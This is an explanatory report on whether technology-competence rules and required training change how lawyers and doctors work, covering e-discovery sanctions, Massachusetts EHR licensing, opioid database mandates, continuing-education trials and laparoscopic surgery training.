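A lawyer can check for this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a search turns up 3,000 relevant documents and leaves 90,000 set aside. The lawyer draws a random sample of 1,500 from the 90,000, has someone read them, and finds that 30 are relevant. That is 2% of the sample, and 2% of 90,000 is 1,800, so the search probably missed about 1,800 relevant documents. It therefore found 3,000 of about 4,800 relevant documents, a recall of 62.5%.

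With 30 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the first search could plausibly have missed about 1,200 to 2,500 in total, which puts its recall between roughly 55% and 71%. The 30 documents are also useful because they contain the words the first search overlooked. A lawyer who has never heard of recall will not think to draw the sample, and neither the judge nor the opponent is likely to notice the omission.

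### How often judges imposed sanctions

Willoughby, Jones and Antine (2010), in *Sanctions for E-Discovery Violations*, reviewed every written federal opinion they could find from before 2010 on a request for e-discovery sanctions. They identified 401 cases, and judges imposed sanctions in 230 of them. According to Above the Law, all three specialized in e-discovery at the law firm King & Spalding, so they knew the field well and earned a living from it.

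In an earlier draft by Willoughby and Jones, whose totals differ slightly, sanction cases rose from six in 2003 to 29 in 2004 and 97 in 2009. The early rise coincides with *Zubulake*, but email was also becoming central to business and lawsuits then, so the growing count does not show that lawyers were getting worse. Judges imposed penalties on defendants about three times as often as on plaintiffs. They dismissed a case or entered a default judgment 36 times, never for conduct they described as mere negligence.

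Courts rarely sanctioned the lawyers themselves. The draft lists thirty cases of sanctions against counsel, including five in which the judge had deferred the decision. Ten of the thirty involved intentional conduct or bad faith, nine involved recklessness, seven gross negligence and four ordinary negligence. The two negligence categories are the closest to incompetence. In all four of the ordinary negligence cases, the lawyers already had the client's material and failed to hand it over in time, which is a lapse in diligence more than in technical skill. Willoughby and Jones also counted *Qualcomm*, where the trial judge had set aside the lawyers' sanctions in 2008.

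A study based on published opinions misses every case in which a judge ruled without writing one. In *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases*, a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, Lee (2011) instead searched the electronic dockets of 19 federal districts for cases filed in 2007 and 2008, then read the docket of each match. Lee found a motion about spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep, in 209 of 131,992 cases, or about 0.15%. Only about half of those involved electronic material.

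Lee found that sanctions motions over electronic evidence succeeded in 20 of the 58 cases (34%) where a judge ruled on them. The rate among the published opinions was 57%. Lee did not find the gap surprising, since judges are more likely to write up some decisions than others, and he thought 58 rulings were too few to support general claims.

The cases were also a poor sample of legal work. They lasted 649 days on average, compared with 253 for civil cases generally, and 16.5% ended at trial, compared with 0.6%. Lee concluded that many were "bad blood" disputes in which the parties could not settle. Such figures will almost never include careless lawyers whose cases settle in eight months, and may well include careful lawyers with furious opponents.

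Lee cautioned against inferring from the rarity of sanctions that they had no effect. A small chance of a severe penalty can be a rational reason to change behavior, and a dispute over electronic evidence raised a party's costs by roughly 10% even if no sanction followed. In an earlier survey by the Center, between 5% and 8% of lawyers in cases with electronic evidence reported that someone had raised a claim of spoliation, and far fewer claims reached a motion. Most of the pressure on lawyers may have come from threats in letters and phone calls, which a docket search cannot find.

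### Why the fall after 2015 measures the rule

Before 2015, the penalty for losing electronic evidence depended heavily on where the case was heard. The federal appeals court for New York held in 2002 that a judge could give an adverse inference instruction for ordinary negligence. Other appeals courts required bad faith. The 2006 safe harbor did little to settle the matter, because judges could avoid it by relying on their inherent power to manage cases. Pierce (2019) reports in *Righting the Ship* that courts and lawyers routinely ignored the safe harbor.

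A completely rewritten Rule 37(e) took effect on December 1, 2015. It applies when a party should have kept information, did not take reasonable steps to do so, and lost it for good. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The judge may impose the harshest penalties, including adverse inference instructions, dismissal and default judgment, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, this test could well have barred the adverse inference instruction that Scheindlin gave in *Zubulake*, because she found that UBS employees had deleted emails willfully but did not determine why they had done so.

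The year-by-year figures on what followed come from Logikcull, which sells e-discovery software. In *ProPublica Report Probes End of Sanctions*, Logikcull reports that federal judges granted 63% of spoliation motions in 2014, and cites an analysis by the news organization ProPublica that puts the rate at 19% in 2019. A decline is plausible, but the numbers are rough. The article gives both 24% and 36% for 2018. Logikcull also drew its later cases from decisions that cite Rule 37(e), which many courts kept ignoring. By early 2017, about 100 trial court opinions had mentioned or applied the rule, while more than 60 others should have but did not.

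Logikcull puts the 2015 rate at 45%, well below the previous year's, although the new rule was in force for only the last month of 2015. Judges may have anticipated the change, which the drafters had debated in public since 2013, or the drop may be due to chance.

Even a perfect count of sanctions would not measure lawyers' competence. Suppose 100 companies lose important emails every year, 70 through carelessness and 30 on purpose. Under a negligence test, a judge can give an adverse inference instruction against all 100. Under the 2015 rule, a judge can give one against only the 30. Severe sanctions could therefore fall by 70% without any change in behavior. The rise in sanctions in the 2000s doesn't measure competence either, because it reflects the growth of electronic evidence and opponents' willingness to complain as well as the quality of anyone's work. Sanctions for citing cases that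 AI invented are easier to interpret in one respect, because a judge can look up whether a case exists.

### Did the work simply move to specialists?

Enforcement seems to have changed what clients paid for. Pierce writes that inconsistent law led potential litigants to spend excessively on keeping data they did not need. Microsoft's in-house lawyers complained to the rule-makers in 2011 that the burden of over-preservation "grows heavier by the day". Keeping everything protects a company against a charge of destroying evidence, but it doesn't make the company better at finding relevant documents.

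Other people did much of the technical work. Logikcull describes parties handing both the work and the risk to law firms and vendors, who could take the blame if something went wrong, and in extreme cases agreeing with the other side to exchange no electronic documents. Large firms built departments for the work, including King & Spalding's "Discovery Center", which Willoughby ran. On this account, the ordinary trial lawyer learned to send an early instruction to preserve documents and to call a specialist, but little else.

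The account fits the evidence better than the idea that sanctions made lawyers in general technically skilled, but the support for it is thin. Logikcull says the outsourcing trend has begun to reverse, but it sells software for bringing the work back in-house and so has an interest in the story. Courts do not routinely collect recall measurements, and no series of them from ordinary cases exists to show whether searches improved. Some lawyers were certainly trying to learn, since the Willoughby draft mentions near-daily courses and weekly webcasts on e-discovery.

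Lawyers could also comply by giving the work to specialists. California's committee offered this as one of three options, and an expert probably serves a client better than a lawyer who took a course last month. But supervising the expert is difficult, because the lawyer has to brief them and decide whether the results are good enough. The Qualcomm lawyers and the lawyer in California's hypothetical case both got into trouble by trusting what the client's people told them about a search. Searches by trained people also need checking, since trained paralegals ran the searches that Blair and Maron tested.

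## How was competence with electronic records required of doctors, and what changed?

Judges taught lawyers about electronic evidence one case at a time, usually after something had gone wrong. Governments acted earlier with doctors. Massachusetts made proficiency with electronic health records (EHRs), the software clinicians use to record, order and review care, a condition of holding a medical license. The federal government paid hospitals and doctors to install and use EHRs. Many states required doctors to look patients up in a prescription database before prescribing opioids. Researchers have studied the payments and the database laws in some detail, but nobody seems to have studied the license condition, the only one of the three measures that required competence.

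### Massachusetts writes proficiency into the license

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to Promote Cost Containment, Transparency and Efficiency* became law in August 2008. One clause required the state's medical board to make license applicants show "a predetermined level of competency" in electronic prescribing, electronic records, computerized entry of medical orders and other health software. The board had until January 1, 2015, when the clause took effect, to set that level.

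The same act also directed health regulators to make computerized ordering a licensing condition for hospitals and community health centers, under regulations due by October 2012. They were to do the same by October 2015 for EHRs that can exchange data with other systems. Doctors and nurses who wanted state help with their student loans had to show competency with health software too.

In August 2012, before the licensing clause took effect, the legislature rewrote it in another law on health costs. Practical Dermatology's *State Legislation of EHRs* reproduces the new wording.

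Applicants now had to "demonstrate proficiency", which meant having at least the skills to comply with the federal "meaningful use" requirements. Doctors and hospitals had to meet those requirements to collect federal payments for using EHRs.

| Year | Form of the rule | What a doctor had to show |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Statute | A level of competency that the board would set in advance |
| 2012 | Statute | Proficiency, meaning at least the skills to comply with the federal meaningful-use requirements |
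| 2015 | Board regulation | Any one of four things, including a three-hour course |

### Why the medical society fought the 2012 wording

The Massachusetts Medical Society feared that the board would read the clause as requiring doctors to take part in the federal program. In *MU licensing regs have Mass docs worried*, Brino quoted the society's president, Ronald Dunlap, who argued that this would be unfair because some doctors at academic centers had no office practice and others did not see enough patients on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, to qualify for the program. Dunlap guessed that 70% to 80% of the state's computer-using doctors were adept, but that more than half of those would not meet the federal standard.

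State senator Richard Moore, the clause's main author, replied that it was about having the skills to meet the standard and did not require federal certification. He was willing to revisit the wording but not to weaken it. In his view, primary care doctors who did not use health information technology were not "practicing safe medicine".

The figures strongly supported the society's case. Only 15,000 doctors in the state had met the federal requirements or were likely to, while more than 40,000 held licenses, according to HealthCare News' *MMS Urges Adoption of Regulations Governing Licensure, Health IT*. A strict reading could have put some 25,000 licenses at risk, most of them held by doctors who were ineligible for the payments under federal law. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.1925* would have deleted the sentence that tied proficiency to meaningful use. The House passed an amendment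 to the requirement, but the Senate rejected it, according to the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Board of Medicine Starts Process of Clarifying Meaningful Use Requirement*.

That left the problem with the board, which could not repeal the statute and did not want to stop thousands of doctors from working. It also worried that doctors in solo and small practices could not afford to install and maintain expensive systems. The board therefore kept the word "proficiency" but accepted several easy kinds of proof. The society then supported the regulation, and its vice president warned the board that removing any of these options would have a profound effect on doctors and patients.

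The society had an interest in a mild rule, but its main objection was sound. Whether doctors qualified for federal payments depended largely on where they worked and which patients they saw, so a skilled user could fail the test and an unskilled one could pass. The board's solution has the same flaw, except that its errors favor the doctor.

### Four ways to prove proficiency

The board issued the final rule on January 2, 2015, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Massachusetts board finalizes EHR proficiency requirements*, and applied it to licenses renewed from April 1. The Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine's *Electronic Health Record (EHR) Questions* (2015) lists the four routes:

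1. Take part in a meaningful-use program as an eligible professional.
2. Have a job, a contract or permission to treat patients at a hospital with such a program.
3. Be a participant or authorized user of the Mass HIway, the state's network for exchanging health data.
4. Complete a three-hour course that covers the objectives and quality measures of meaningful use.

A doctor has to do this only once. The second route requires no evidence that the doctor has ever opened the hospital's EHR. The course must cover the federal program's objectives, but it need not teach a particular system or include a test. Its three hours can count toward the ten hours of risk-management education doctors already need, so it need not take extra time. Doctors don't have to own an EHR. Those who aren't practicing, and those with administrative or volunteer licenses, are exempt.

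The board was stricter about deadlines than about doctors' skill with computers. Under its Policy 15-03 (2015), a waiver only postpones the requirement for 90 days. The licensing director can grant one only for illness or active military service, and must pass any other request to a committee. First-time applicants cannot get a waiver.

The rule is still in force. The regulation, the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine's *Licensing and the Practice of Medicine*, keeps all four routes. In September 2026, the hospital system Mass General Brigham's guide for its doctors, *Physician Licensing Fees and Eligibility Requirements*, still listed EHR proficiency as a one-time requirement. But the rule's content is out of date. The course must discuss the "core and menu objectives" of meaningful use, a division that federal regulators dropped in 2015, and they renamed the program in 2018.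 The rule is a fair example of the dated list that Perlman wanted the lawyers' Comment 8 to avoid.

No published study seems to have measured whether the rule made any doctor better at using an EHR. The board collects doctors' statements that they qualify, which don't show how well they perform. A comparison with a neighboring state would probably find little difference, because so many Massachusetts doctors could comply without doing anything new. About 70% of the state's providers already had an EHR two years before the rule began, according to an official estimate that Brino reported. Doctors who took the course were probably the only ones who learned anything because of the rule, and the course was about a payment program.

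### Paying hospitals to adopt

Congress created the payments in the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009. *EMR usability and patient safety* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2025) puts the federal investment at about $40 billion. A doctor could earn up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people over 65. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to eligible doctors who had not met the standard. Hospitals faced similar bonuses and penalties.

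To qualify, a doctor or hospital had to use certified software and meet a list of objectives. In the first stage, a doctor had to meet fifteen core objectives and five more chosen from a menu of ten. Most had a threshold that the software could check. For example, doctors had to send more than 40% of eligible prescriptions electronically and record the smoking status of more than half of their patients aged 13 or over.

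Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains In Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, estimated the effect of the payments on EHR adoption. They used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare ordinary short-stay hospitals, which could receive the payments, with psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, which could not. The figures are the average yearly increase, in percentage points, in the share of hospitals with an EHR.

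| Hospitals | Before the payments (2008–2010) | After they began (2011–2015) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adoption sped up by 11.0 percentage points a year among eligible hospitals and by 3.2 points among hospitals that received no payments. Adler-Milstein and Jha put the difference at 7.9 points, using unrounded figures. On this estimate, the payments caused about 70% of the acceleration among eligible hospitals, and the rest would have happened anyway.

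The comparison is imperfect because psychiatric hospitals differ from general ones in their budgets and in how well standard software suits their work. Congress also passed the act two years before the first payments, so some hospitals may have bought early, making the effect look smaller, and others may have waited for the money, making it look larger. Neither problem seems likely to explain away a jump from 3.2 to 14.2 points a year. The evidence of an effect is much better here than for any of the lawyers' technology duties.

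Hospital adoption figures for electronic health records (EHRs) are evidence about purchasing. In the national survey behind such figures, a hospital has a basic EHR if a set list of functions is running in at least one clinical unit. A hospital can meet that definition while its doctors copy forward old notes, order from the wrong menu or ask a resident to do the typing. The meaningful-use thresholds came closer to measuring conduct, since somebody had to send the prescriptions, but a doctor who sent 41% of them electronically passed whether or not the doses were right, so the thresholds didn't measure skill either.

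### Ordering doctors to check a database

State laws on opioid prescribing required doctors to use a specific tool at specific times, rather than to show that they were skilled. The tool was the prescription drug monitoring program, a state database in which pharmacies record the opioids and other controlled drugs they dispense. A doctor who looks up a patient can see whether other doctors are already prescribing the same kind of drug. At first, consulting the databases was voluntary, and few doctors did it. Kentucky in 2012 and New York in 2013 were early to adopt broad laws requiring doctors to check the database before prescribing an opioid.

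Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, used Medicare drug claims to compare the two kinds of law. They found no effect on signs of misuse where the state only made a database available. Where the state required a check, the share of enrollees getting opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. Both behaviors were already rare, so the reductions affected a small part of all prescribing.

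The effect was larger where doctors had to check the database in many circumstances than where they had to check it only if they were suspicious. This makes sense, because a duty that depends on suspicion does not apply when a doctor wrongly suspects nothing, which is when checking would help most.

Medicare enrollees are mostly older, and younger adults might have responded differently. Grecu, Dave and Saffer (2019), in *Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse*, looked instead at addiction treatment admissions and deaths. They too found that a database alone had no substantial effect, but that abuse fell where doctors had to check it. The effects were generally strongest among people aged 18 to 24.

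*Mandatory Provider Review And Pain Clinic Laws Reduce The Amounts Of Opioids Prescribed And Overdose Death Rates* (Dowell and colleagues, 2016) studied states that both required database checks and regulated pain clinics. The amount of opioids prescribed fell by 8%, and deaths from prescription opioids fell by 12%. Because the states had both kinds of law, these declines cannot be credited to the database checks alone.

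### What happened to patients who lost their supply

People dependent on prescription opioids may turn to heroin if they can no longer get them. Kim (2021), in *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic*, found that two years after states began requiring checks, they had 0.9 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people every six months than comparison states. In a state of ten million people, that is 90 more deaths every six months, enough to offset the reduction in prescription opioid deaths.

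Other results suggest the opposite. Dowell and colleagues saw heroin deaths fall, though not by a statistically significant amount, and Grecu and colleagues found fewer treatment admissions for cocaine and marijuana. The disagreement is hard to resolve because illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading through the eastern states in the same years, and several of those states were among the first to require checks. The evidence that mandates changed prescribing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they saved lives overall.

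How the mandates changed prescribing also matters for a duty of competence. A look-up gives the doctor information, but it also takes time, and a busy doctor may avoid it by prescribing something else. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024) tried to separate these two effects in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, a study of Kentucky's mandate, and concluded that the hassle accounted for most of the fall in opioid prescribing. If so, the law worked mainly by making opioids more trouble to prescribe, and only partly by making doctors better informed. Some of the patients who went without would have needed the drug.

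States could mandate database searches without convincing doctors that the database was useful, whereas the vaccine recommendations in Pathman's survey depended on persuasion. A state could also easily check compliance by comparing a doctor's prescriptions with the log of searches. The log does not record whether the doctor read or understood the result, and doctors routinely override alerts from other software.

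### How much training doctors get

None of these laws determined how well doctors use EHRs. One of the largest recent sources on their training is a national survey by Schwappach and colleagues of 1,933 doctors in Switzerland, about three-quarters of them in hospitals. Of all the doctors surveyed, 48.0% had received less than four hours of training on their EHR, another 8.3% had received none, and only 5.7% had received more than sixteen hours.

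Even so, 68% rated their own proficiency as advanced or expert, and 2.6% reported having problems with the system, but nobody tested them. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's search study were just as confident and were wrong, so self-ratings deserve little weight. Schwappach and colleagues cite an earlier study that gave doctors standard tasks on two EHRs widely used in Switzerland. The error rates were 27% on one and 40% on the other, and exceeded 50% in some scenarios.

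Only 9.5% of the doctors invited answered the survey, and those angry about their software may have been more likely to reply. The results also may not apply to the United States, which has different products and rules. Still, smaller studies elsewhere suggest that short training is common. In *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, only 31.3% of 176 doctors felt that their initial training had prepared them well. The hospital in *Analyses of electronic health records utilization in a large community hospital* gave new doctors one two-hour session during orientation and left them to learn the rest themselves. Its clinicians spent 3.7 hours a day in the EHR.

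### Does extra EHR training help?

*Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool* (DiAngi, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) describes Home 4 Dinner, a program at Stanford Children's Health in California. All the clinicians had received five to ten hours of group training when the system went live in 2014. About twenty months later, trainers watched volunteers use the EHR with patients and drew up an individual training plan for each volunteer. Clinicians who saw outpatients then had one-to-one sessions of an hour or two, and most chose to have one or two sessions.

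The 147 clinicians who completed the program and both surveys said they knew more about all seven EHR functions the surveys covered. Their preference lists, which save doctors from searching for common orders, grew from an average of 38.1 entries to 63.5. Their sense of control over their EHR workload rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but their satisfaction with the EHR did not change.

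DiAngi and colleagues also used the system's log to calculate how long clinicians were logged in outside clinic hours. This time fell from 0.39 hours per scheduled hour of patient care before training to 0.37 afterward, a difference well within chance. The clinicians' own estimates fell by nearly an hour a week, from 5.0 hours to 4.1, but this drop also missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Clinicians replied somewhat faster to patients' calls and test results, but again not by enough to rule out chance.

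The study had no control group, and only 26% of eligible clinicians completed it, some of whom could earn a bonus for taking part. Those conditions would normally make a program look more effective than it is, so the finding that this one saved no logged time is more convincing. But the study did not measure errors, so it cannot show whether the training made care safer.

Most training studies measure less than that one did. In *Integrating Patient-Centered Electronic Health Record Communication Training into Resident Onboarding*, 158 new doctors took a session on how to use an EHR without neglecting the patient in the room. Their average rating of their own knowledge and ability rose from 3.1 to 3.9 out of 5, and 70.9% planned to change how they worked, but nobody observed whether they did. Other evidence addresses whether required courses in general change what practitioners do, but these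 studies show how much the answer depends on what researchers measure.

Time spent in the EHR is also an imperfect measure of competence. *Association Between Proficiency and Efficiency in Electronic Health Records Among Pediatricians* compared proficiency scores with the average time that 56 general pediatricians and 48 specialists spent in the system per appointment. More proficient generalists spent less time in it, but more proficient specialists spent more, so a hospital that judged its doctors by speed could underrate some of its most proficient users. Those specialists may have been using functions that others ignored, or the demands of their work may have both kept them in the record longer and made them better at using it.

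### The doctor, the product and the hospital

Training individual doctors has limited effect if the software is poor. Schwappach and colleagues asked doctors to rate their electronic health record system on 25 statements about its usability and safety, then analyzed 556 responses covering seven products at eighteen hospital sites. Differences between products accounted for about 38% of the variation in ratings, differences between hospitals using the same product for 51%, and differences between doctors at the same hospital for only 11%.

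The hospitals' share is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 28% to 74%, and a rating of the software does not measure the doctor's skill. Still, doctors who worked with the same installation largely agreed about it, while doctors elsewhere with the same product could have a quite different experience. The researchers point to the hospital's IT department, which adapts the system to its users and supports them. Massachusetts required individual doctors to prove proficiency, although doctors usually don't choose the product or decide how it is set up.

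## Does required training change how well practitioners use a tool?

Massachusetts let doctors prove their skill with electronic records by taking a three-hour course that did not have to include a test. Similarly, in most required professional training, a regulator sets a number of hours, an approved provider runs the course, and the practitioner reports having attended. Surgeons and radiologists also face stricter requirements, such as completing a set number of supervised cases or passing an examination. Researchers have studied both kinds of training, but they have measured knowledge and technique far more often than outcomes for clients or patients.

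### One hour a year for lawyers

In 2016 Florida became the first state to require lawyers to take courses in technology, according to Hoddinott (2019). Florida lawyers already had to complete 30 hours of continuing education every three years. One proposal from The Florida Bar would have raised the total to 36, with at least six hours in technology. The Supreme Court of Florida received a smaller version, and its order, *In Re* (2016), set the total at 33 hours from January 2017, with three in approved technology programs. The court received no comments. John Stewart, a lawyer who helped lead the push, told the ABA Journal that there was "almost no pushback from the lawyer population".

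The small cost may explain why. Schein's *Mandatory Continuing Legal Education* (2020) puts a course at about $100 an hour and a lawyer's time at a modest $250 an hour. Florida requires three hours over three years, which comes to roughly $350 a year. The order that adopted the rule also added a comment that lawyers can hire a nonlawyer adviser with technological skill, so the court probably did not expect three hours to make anyone an expert.

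Two other states followed with similar rules.

| State | In force from | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | January 2017 | Three hours of technology courses every three years |
| North Carolina | 2019 | One hour of technology training every year |
| New York | July 2023 | One hour on cybersecurity, privacy and data protection every two years |

In 2024 the Supreme Court of Florida issued another order, also titled *In Re*, that cut the state's total back to 30 hours but kept the three hours for technology. None of the three states makes lawyers pass a test, though an ABA commission that called for compulsory continuing education in 1986 also suggested that examinations might be in order. According to Schein, the commission proposed no way to measure whether its recommendations improved legal services.

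Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the Florida, North Carolina or New York rule. A good evaluation would test the software skills of lawyers in Florida and in a similar state, before and after the rule took effect. The closest evidence concerns compulsory legal education in general. When Schein wrote, Massachusetts, Maryland, Michigan, South Dakota and the District of Columbia did not require it, and he found that discipline and malpractice claims were no higher there than elsewhere. Schein opposes making the courses compulsory but does not object to the courses themselves.

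His comparison is weak evidence either way. The five jurisdictions can differ from the other 46 in many ways, including how eagerly their regulators pursue complaints, and lawyers there may take courses voluntarily. Sirota (2022), in *Can Continuing Legal Education Pass the Test?*, complains that the requirement has gone unexamined for 45 years. She recommends that lawyers learn from medicine, where researchers have tested continuing education for decades and educators have moved away from lectures that give credit for attendance.

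### What trials of medical courses found

The largest body of evidence is Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a review of randomized trials that Forsetlund and colleagues updated in 2021. It covers 215 studies with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them doctors. It mainly compares professionals who attended a course, seminar or workshop with those who did not. For each trial, the reviewers adjusted the difference between the two groups after the training for any difference before it.

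| Outcome | Comparisons | Median gain, in percentage points | Middle half of results | Adjusted average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the recommended practice | 65 | 4.0 | 0.3 to 13.0 | 6.8 |
| Patients' health | 15 | 0.1 | 0.0 to 4.0 | 3.3 |

If untrained doctors follow a recommendation with 50 of every 100 patients, the median course would raise that to 54. A quarter of courses produced a gain of 0.3 percentage points or less, but some did much better than the rest, which pulls the average above the median. Patient outcomes improved even less, with almost no change in the typical comparison. These figures cover yes-or-no outcomes. On continuous measures, the median improvement was 20% for practice and 2% for patients.

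Forsetlund and colleagues also found that courses may work less well when they teach complex behavior, which matters here because using a records system or a search tool well is harder than remembering to order a test. Shorter meetings may do better than longer ones, so a regulator cannot assume that six hours would achieve twice as much as three. Feedback and goal-setting also seemed to help. But these patterns come from comparing different trials, and trials with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger effects.

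The evidence on teaching methods conflicts. Lectures appeared to do better than interactive sessions in the Cochrane comparison across trials, but the few trials that compared the two directly were too weak to show which works better. *Effective in-service training design and delivery*, a literature review, summarizes Mansouri and Lockyer's (2007) analysis of 31 studies, which found larger effects from interactive courses for small groups of doctors from one specialty. The analysis also found that courses had a medium effect on knowledge but only a small one on doctors' performance and patients' health. An end-of-course quiz would therefore overstate how much most training improves practice and patients' health.

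Lawyers' training requirements will probably change practice less than the median medical course did. Many of the medical trials tested courses built around a specific recommended practice, while Florida lawyers can choose any approved technology program, even one that doesn't cover the software in their office. A column in the ABA Journal's *The New Normal* series argued that lectures can convey a few broad themes but are poor for teaching a practical skill. By that reasoning, an hour on the dangers of fraudulent email would be a better use of the requirement than an hour on how to use a spreadsheet.

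### Lawyers who took a test

In his audit of Kia's outside law firms, Casey Flaherty gave junior lawyers mock assignments, such as formatting a court motion in Word, preparing exhibits as PDFs and building an exhibit index in Excel. He could finish in 30 minutes and set the pass mark at an hour. Nine firms took the test, one of them twice, and all failed. The fastest lawyer's pace was two and a half hours, the slowest's was eight and the median was five.

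Flaherty's numbers are less precise than they look. He stopped people as soon as they began doing by hand something the software could do automatically, then estimated how long they would have taken. He also changed the test each time he gave it, and he admits that ten tests cannot measure how much time the profession wastes. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain, and he describes how it arises. Adding a clause to a properly formatted contract took him 12 seconds, because Word renumbered everything after it. Adding the same clause to a contract numbered by hand took ten minutes.

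Many firms already had templates that would have prevented this, and solid training programs that few lawyers attended. Flaherty thought that lawyers who did not know such features existed had no reason to look for them and considered their skills adequate until they took the test. Doctors with little training rated themselves just as generously in the Swiss survey of electronic records. Flaherty therefore gave firms a financial reason to improve by cutting a failing firm's rates by 5% until its lawyers passed, according to the University of Georgia law school's magazine, the Advocate (2015).

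None had passed when he wrote, so the audit is better evidence that skills were lacking than that training improves them. Keesal, Young & Logan, a California law firm, later used a commercial version of the test before and after training its staff. The firm had reason to worry about its lawyers in particular, because they did 80% of the typing in Word in 2014, up from 39% in 2004. Anyone who could already do a task skipped the training for it, which cut total training time to about a third. Average scores rose by more than 40%, and everyone reached the firm's threshold.

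Those results came from the firm and the company that sells the test, and there was no untrained group for comparison. People also tend to improve on a test they have taken before. The firm found that lawyers with high initial scores had historically collected a larger share of the fees they billed, which suggests that the test measures something clients notice. Nobody reported whether clients' bills fell after the training.

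### What law schools teach

A regulator could avoid some of these problems if lawyers learned the tools before they qualified. *Taking on the Ethical Obligation of Technology Competency in the Academy* (de Perio Wittman and Brown, 2023) draws on surveys of American law schools in 2017 and 2020 and a 2021 search of the websites of all 199 accredited schools. Nearly 98% of the schools offered at least one technology-related course. There were 670 such courses in total, a little over three per school.

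Few law students had to take a technology course. Only eight schools met the researchers' standard for full commitment, and only one, the University of North Texas, required every student in the basic law degree to complete training in technology for practice. The courses also tended to teach about technology more than how to use it. Cybersecurity came up in 197 of them and AI in 96. In the 2020 survey, 39% of schools covered Word in specialized technology courses and 37% covered Excel. None covered either in the ordinary courses that every student takes, such as contracts or civil procedure.

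More than half of the schools that answered in 2020 gave credit for technology courses, up from 44% in 2017. But only 43 schools replied in 2017 and 42 in 2020, and they were not necessarily the same schools, so part of the rise could come from who answered. De Perio Wittman and Brown also point out that a topic on a syllabus may take five minutes or five hours. Their study measured what schools offered, and nobody gave the students Flaherty's test.

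### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

Surgeons learned the risks of short training courses from laparoscopic gallbladder removal, which they adopted very quickly. In laparoscopic, or keyhole, surgery, a surgeon works with long instruments through small cuts and watches the operation on a screen. American surgeons began removing gallbladders this way in 1988, and by 1992 they were using the technique for about 80% of gallbladder removals. Patients recovered faster and had smaller scars. Thousands of established surgeons learned the technique in courses lasting two or three days, often practicing on pigs, and then operated on people.

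The main danger was an injury to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The surgeon has to cut a smaller duct that connects it to the gallbladder, and the two can look alike on a flat screen. Cutting the wrong one usually requires major repair surgery and sometimes causes lasting illness or death.

A 1993 study by See, Cooper and Fisher followed urologists after a two-day course in laparoscopic surgery. Those who operated without further training were more than three times as likely to report a complication as those who sought more. The surgeons chose whether to get more training, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with, but the result fits other researchers' findings about early cases.

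In June 1992, after reports of deaths and serious injuries, New York State's health department issued guidance to hospitals on keyhole surgery. Surgeons were to perform at least fifteen of these operations under supervision before doing them alone. Hospitals could enforce this through surgeons' operating privileges.

Moore and Bennett (1995) published the best-known estimate of how long the danger lasted. They analyzed 8,839 gallbladder operations by 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club, who pooled their records. There were 15 bile duct injuries, about 90% of them within a surgeon's first 30 cases. Using a statistical model, they estimated the risk of injury at 1.7% in a surgeon's first case and 0.17% in the fiftieth.

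In the same figures, the injuries were concentrated in surgeons' first 30 operations. If all 55 surgeons did at least that many, 13 or 14 of the injuries occurred among their first 1,650 patients, a rate of about 0.8%, and one or two among the remaining 7,200 or so. New York's fifteen supervised cases would have covered only half of those 30 operations. However, the estimate rests on only 15 injuries and on surgeons who volunteered their own records. Flum and colleagues (2003) found bile duct injuries in about 0.5% of some 1.6 million Medicare patients whose gallbladders surgeons removed between 1992 and 1999, three times the rate in the club's records. Those patients were older, which may account for some of the difference.

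No study seems to have isolated the effect of New York's guidance, and doing so would be hard. More surgeons got past their early cases every month, so injuries per operation should have fallen even without a rule. Hospitals began teaching the operation to trainees over several years instead of in a weekend. In 1995 Strasberg and colleagues described the "critical view of safety", a set of structures that a surgeon should see clearly before cutting anything. Any of these changes could have reduced injuries as much as supervision did.

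In Maryland, Steiner and colleagues (1994) found that the death rate per gallbladder removal fell by a third after the new method arrived, but the number of deaths did not fall because surgeons operated on so many more people. Training makes each operation safer, but it doesn't ensure that surgeons operate only on patients who need it.

### A test for hands

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons responded to weekend courses by introducing a testing program, the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, in 2004. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam and then perform five timed tasks inside a training box, such as moving small pegs, cutting out a marked circle and tying knots with the long instruments. The American Board of Surgery made the program's certificate a condition of board certification for surgeons finishing their training from the 2009–10 academic year.

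There is reasonable evidence that practicing for the test improves performance in the operating room. Sroka and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned fewer than twenty trainee surgeons to practice the test's tasks until proficient or to continue their usual training. Observers then scored them as they removed patients' gallbladders, and the group that had practiced improved more. The trial was far too small to detect a difference in bile duct injuries, which even inexperienced surgeons rarely cause.

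A larger effect on injuries is doubtful because the test does not measure their usual cause. Way and colleagues (2003) studied 252 bile duct injuries and concluded that the surgeon had misread the anatomy on the screen in 97% of them, while poor technical skill played a part in only 3%. In a 2001 survey of surgeons by Archer and colleagues, about a third of reported injuries happened after the surgeon's 200th case.

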